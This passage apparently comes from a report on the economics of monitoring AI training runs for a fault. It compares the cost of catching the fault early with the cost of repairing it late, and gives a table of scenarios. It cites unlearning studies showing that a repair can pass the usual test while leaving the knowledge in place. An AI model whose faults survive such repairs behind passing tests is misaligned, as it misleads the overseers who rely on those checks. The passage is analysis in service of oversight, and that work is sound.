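If 10% of runs develop the fault, the monitor detects it in 9% of all runs and raises a false alarm in another 18%. Monitoring and checks cost an average of $10,000 + 0.27 × $5,000 = $11,350 per run. Each fault caught early saves $170,000, an average of $15,300 per run. Acting early therefore saves a net $3,950 per run.

This result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows.

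| Runs that develop the fault | Late repairs that work | Cost of monitoring and checks | Saved on repairs | Cheaper approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | $11,350 | $15,300 | Acting early, by $3,950 |
| 2% | 75% | $11,070 | $3,060 | Waiting, by $8,010 |
| 10% | 95% | $11,350 | −$2,700 | Waiting, by $14,050 |

If a late repair works 75% of the time, monitoring pays for itself when more than about 7% of runs develop the fault. In the last row, the late repair is so reliable that it costs less on average than an early one, so the company loses money even on the faults it catches during training.

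The calculation assumes that the company can tell whether a late repair has worked. The unlearning studies suggest this is often the weakest assumption, because a repair can pass the usual test and leave the knowledge in place. If a third of the apparently successful repairs only hide the fault, and the company counts those as failures, the true success rate is 50% and the average late repair costs $520,000. With a fault in 10% of runs, acting early is then cheaper by $26,450 per run.
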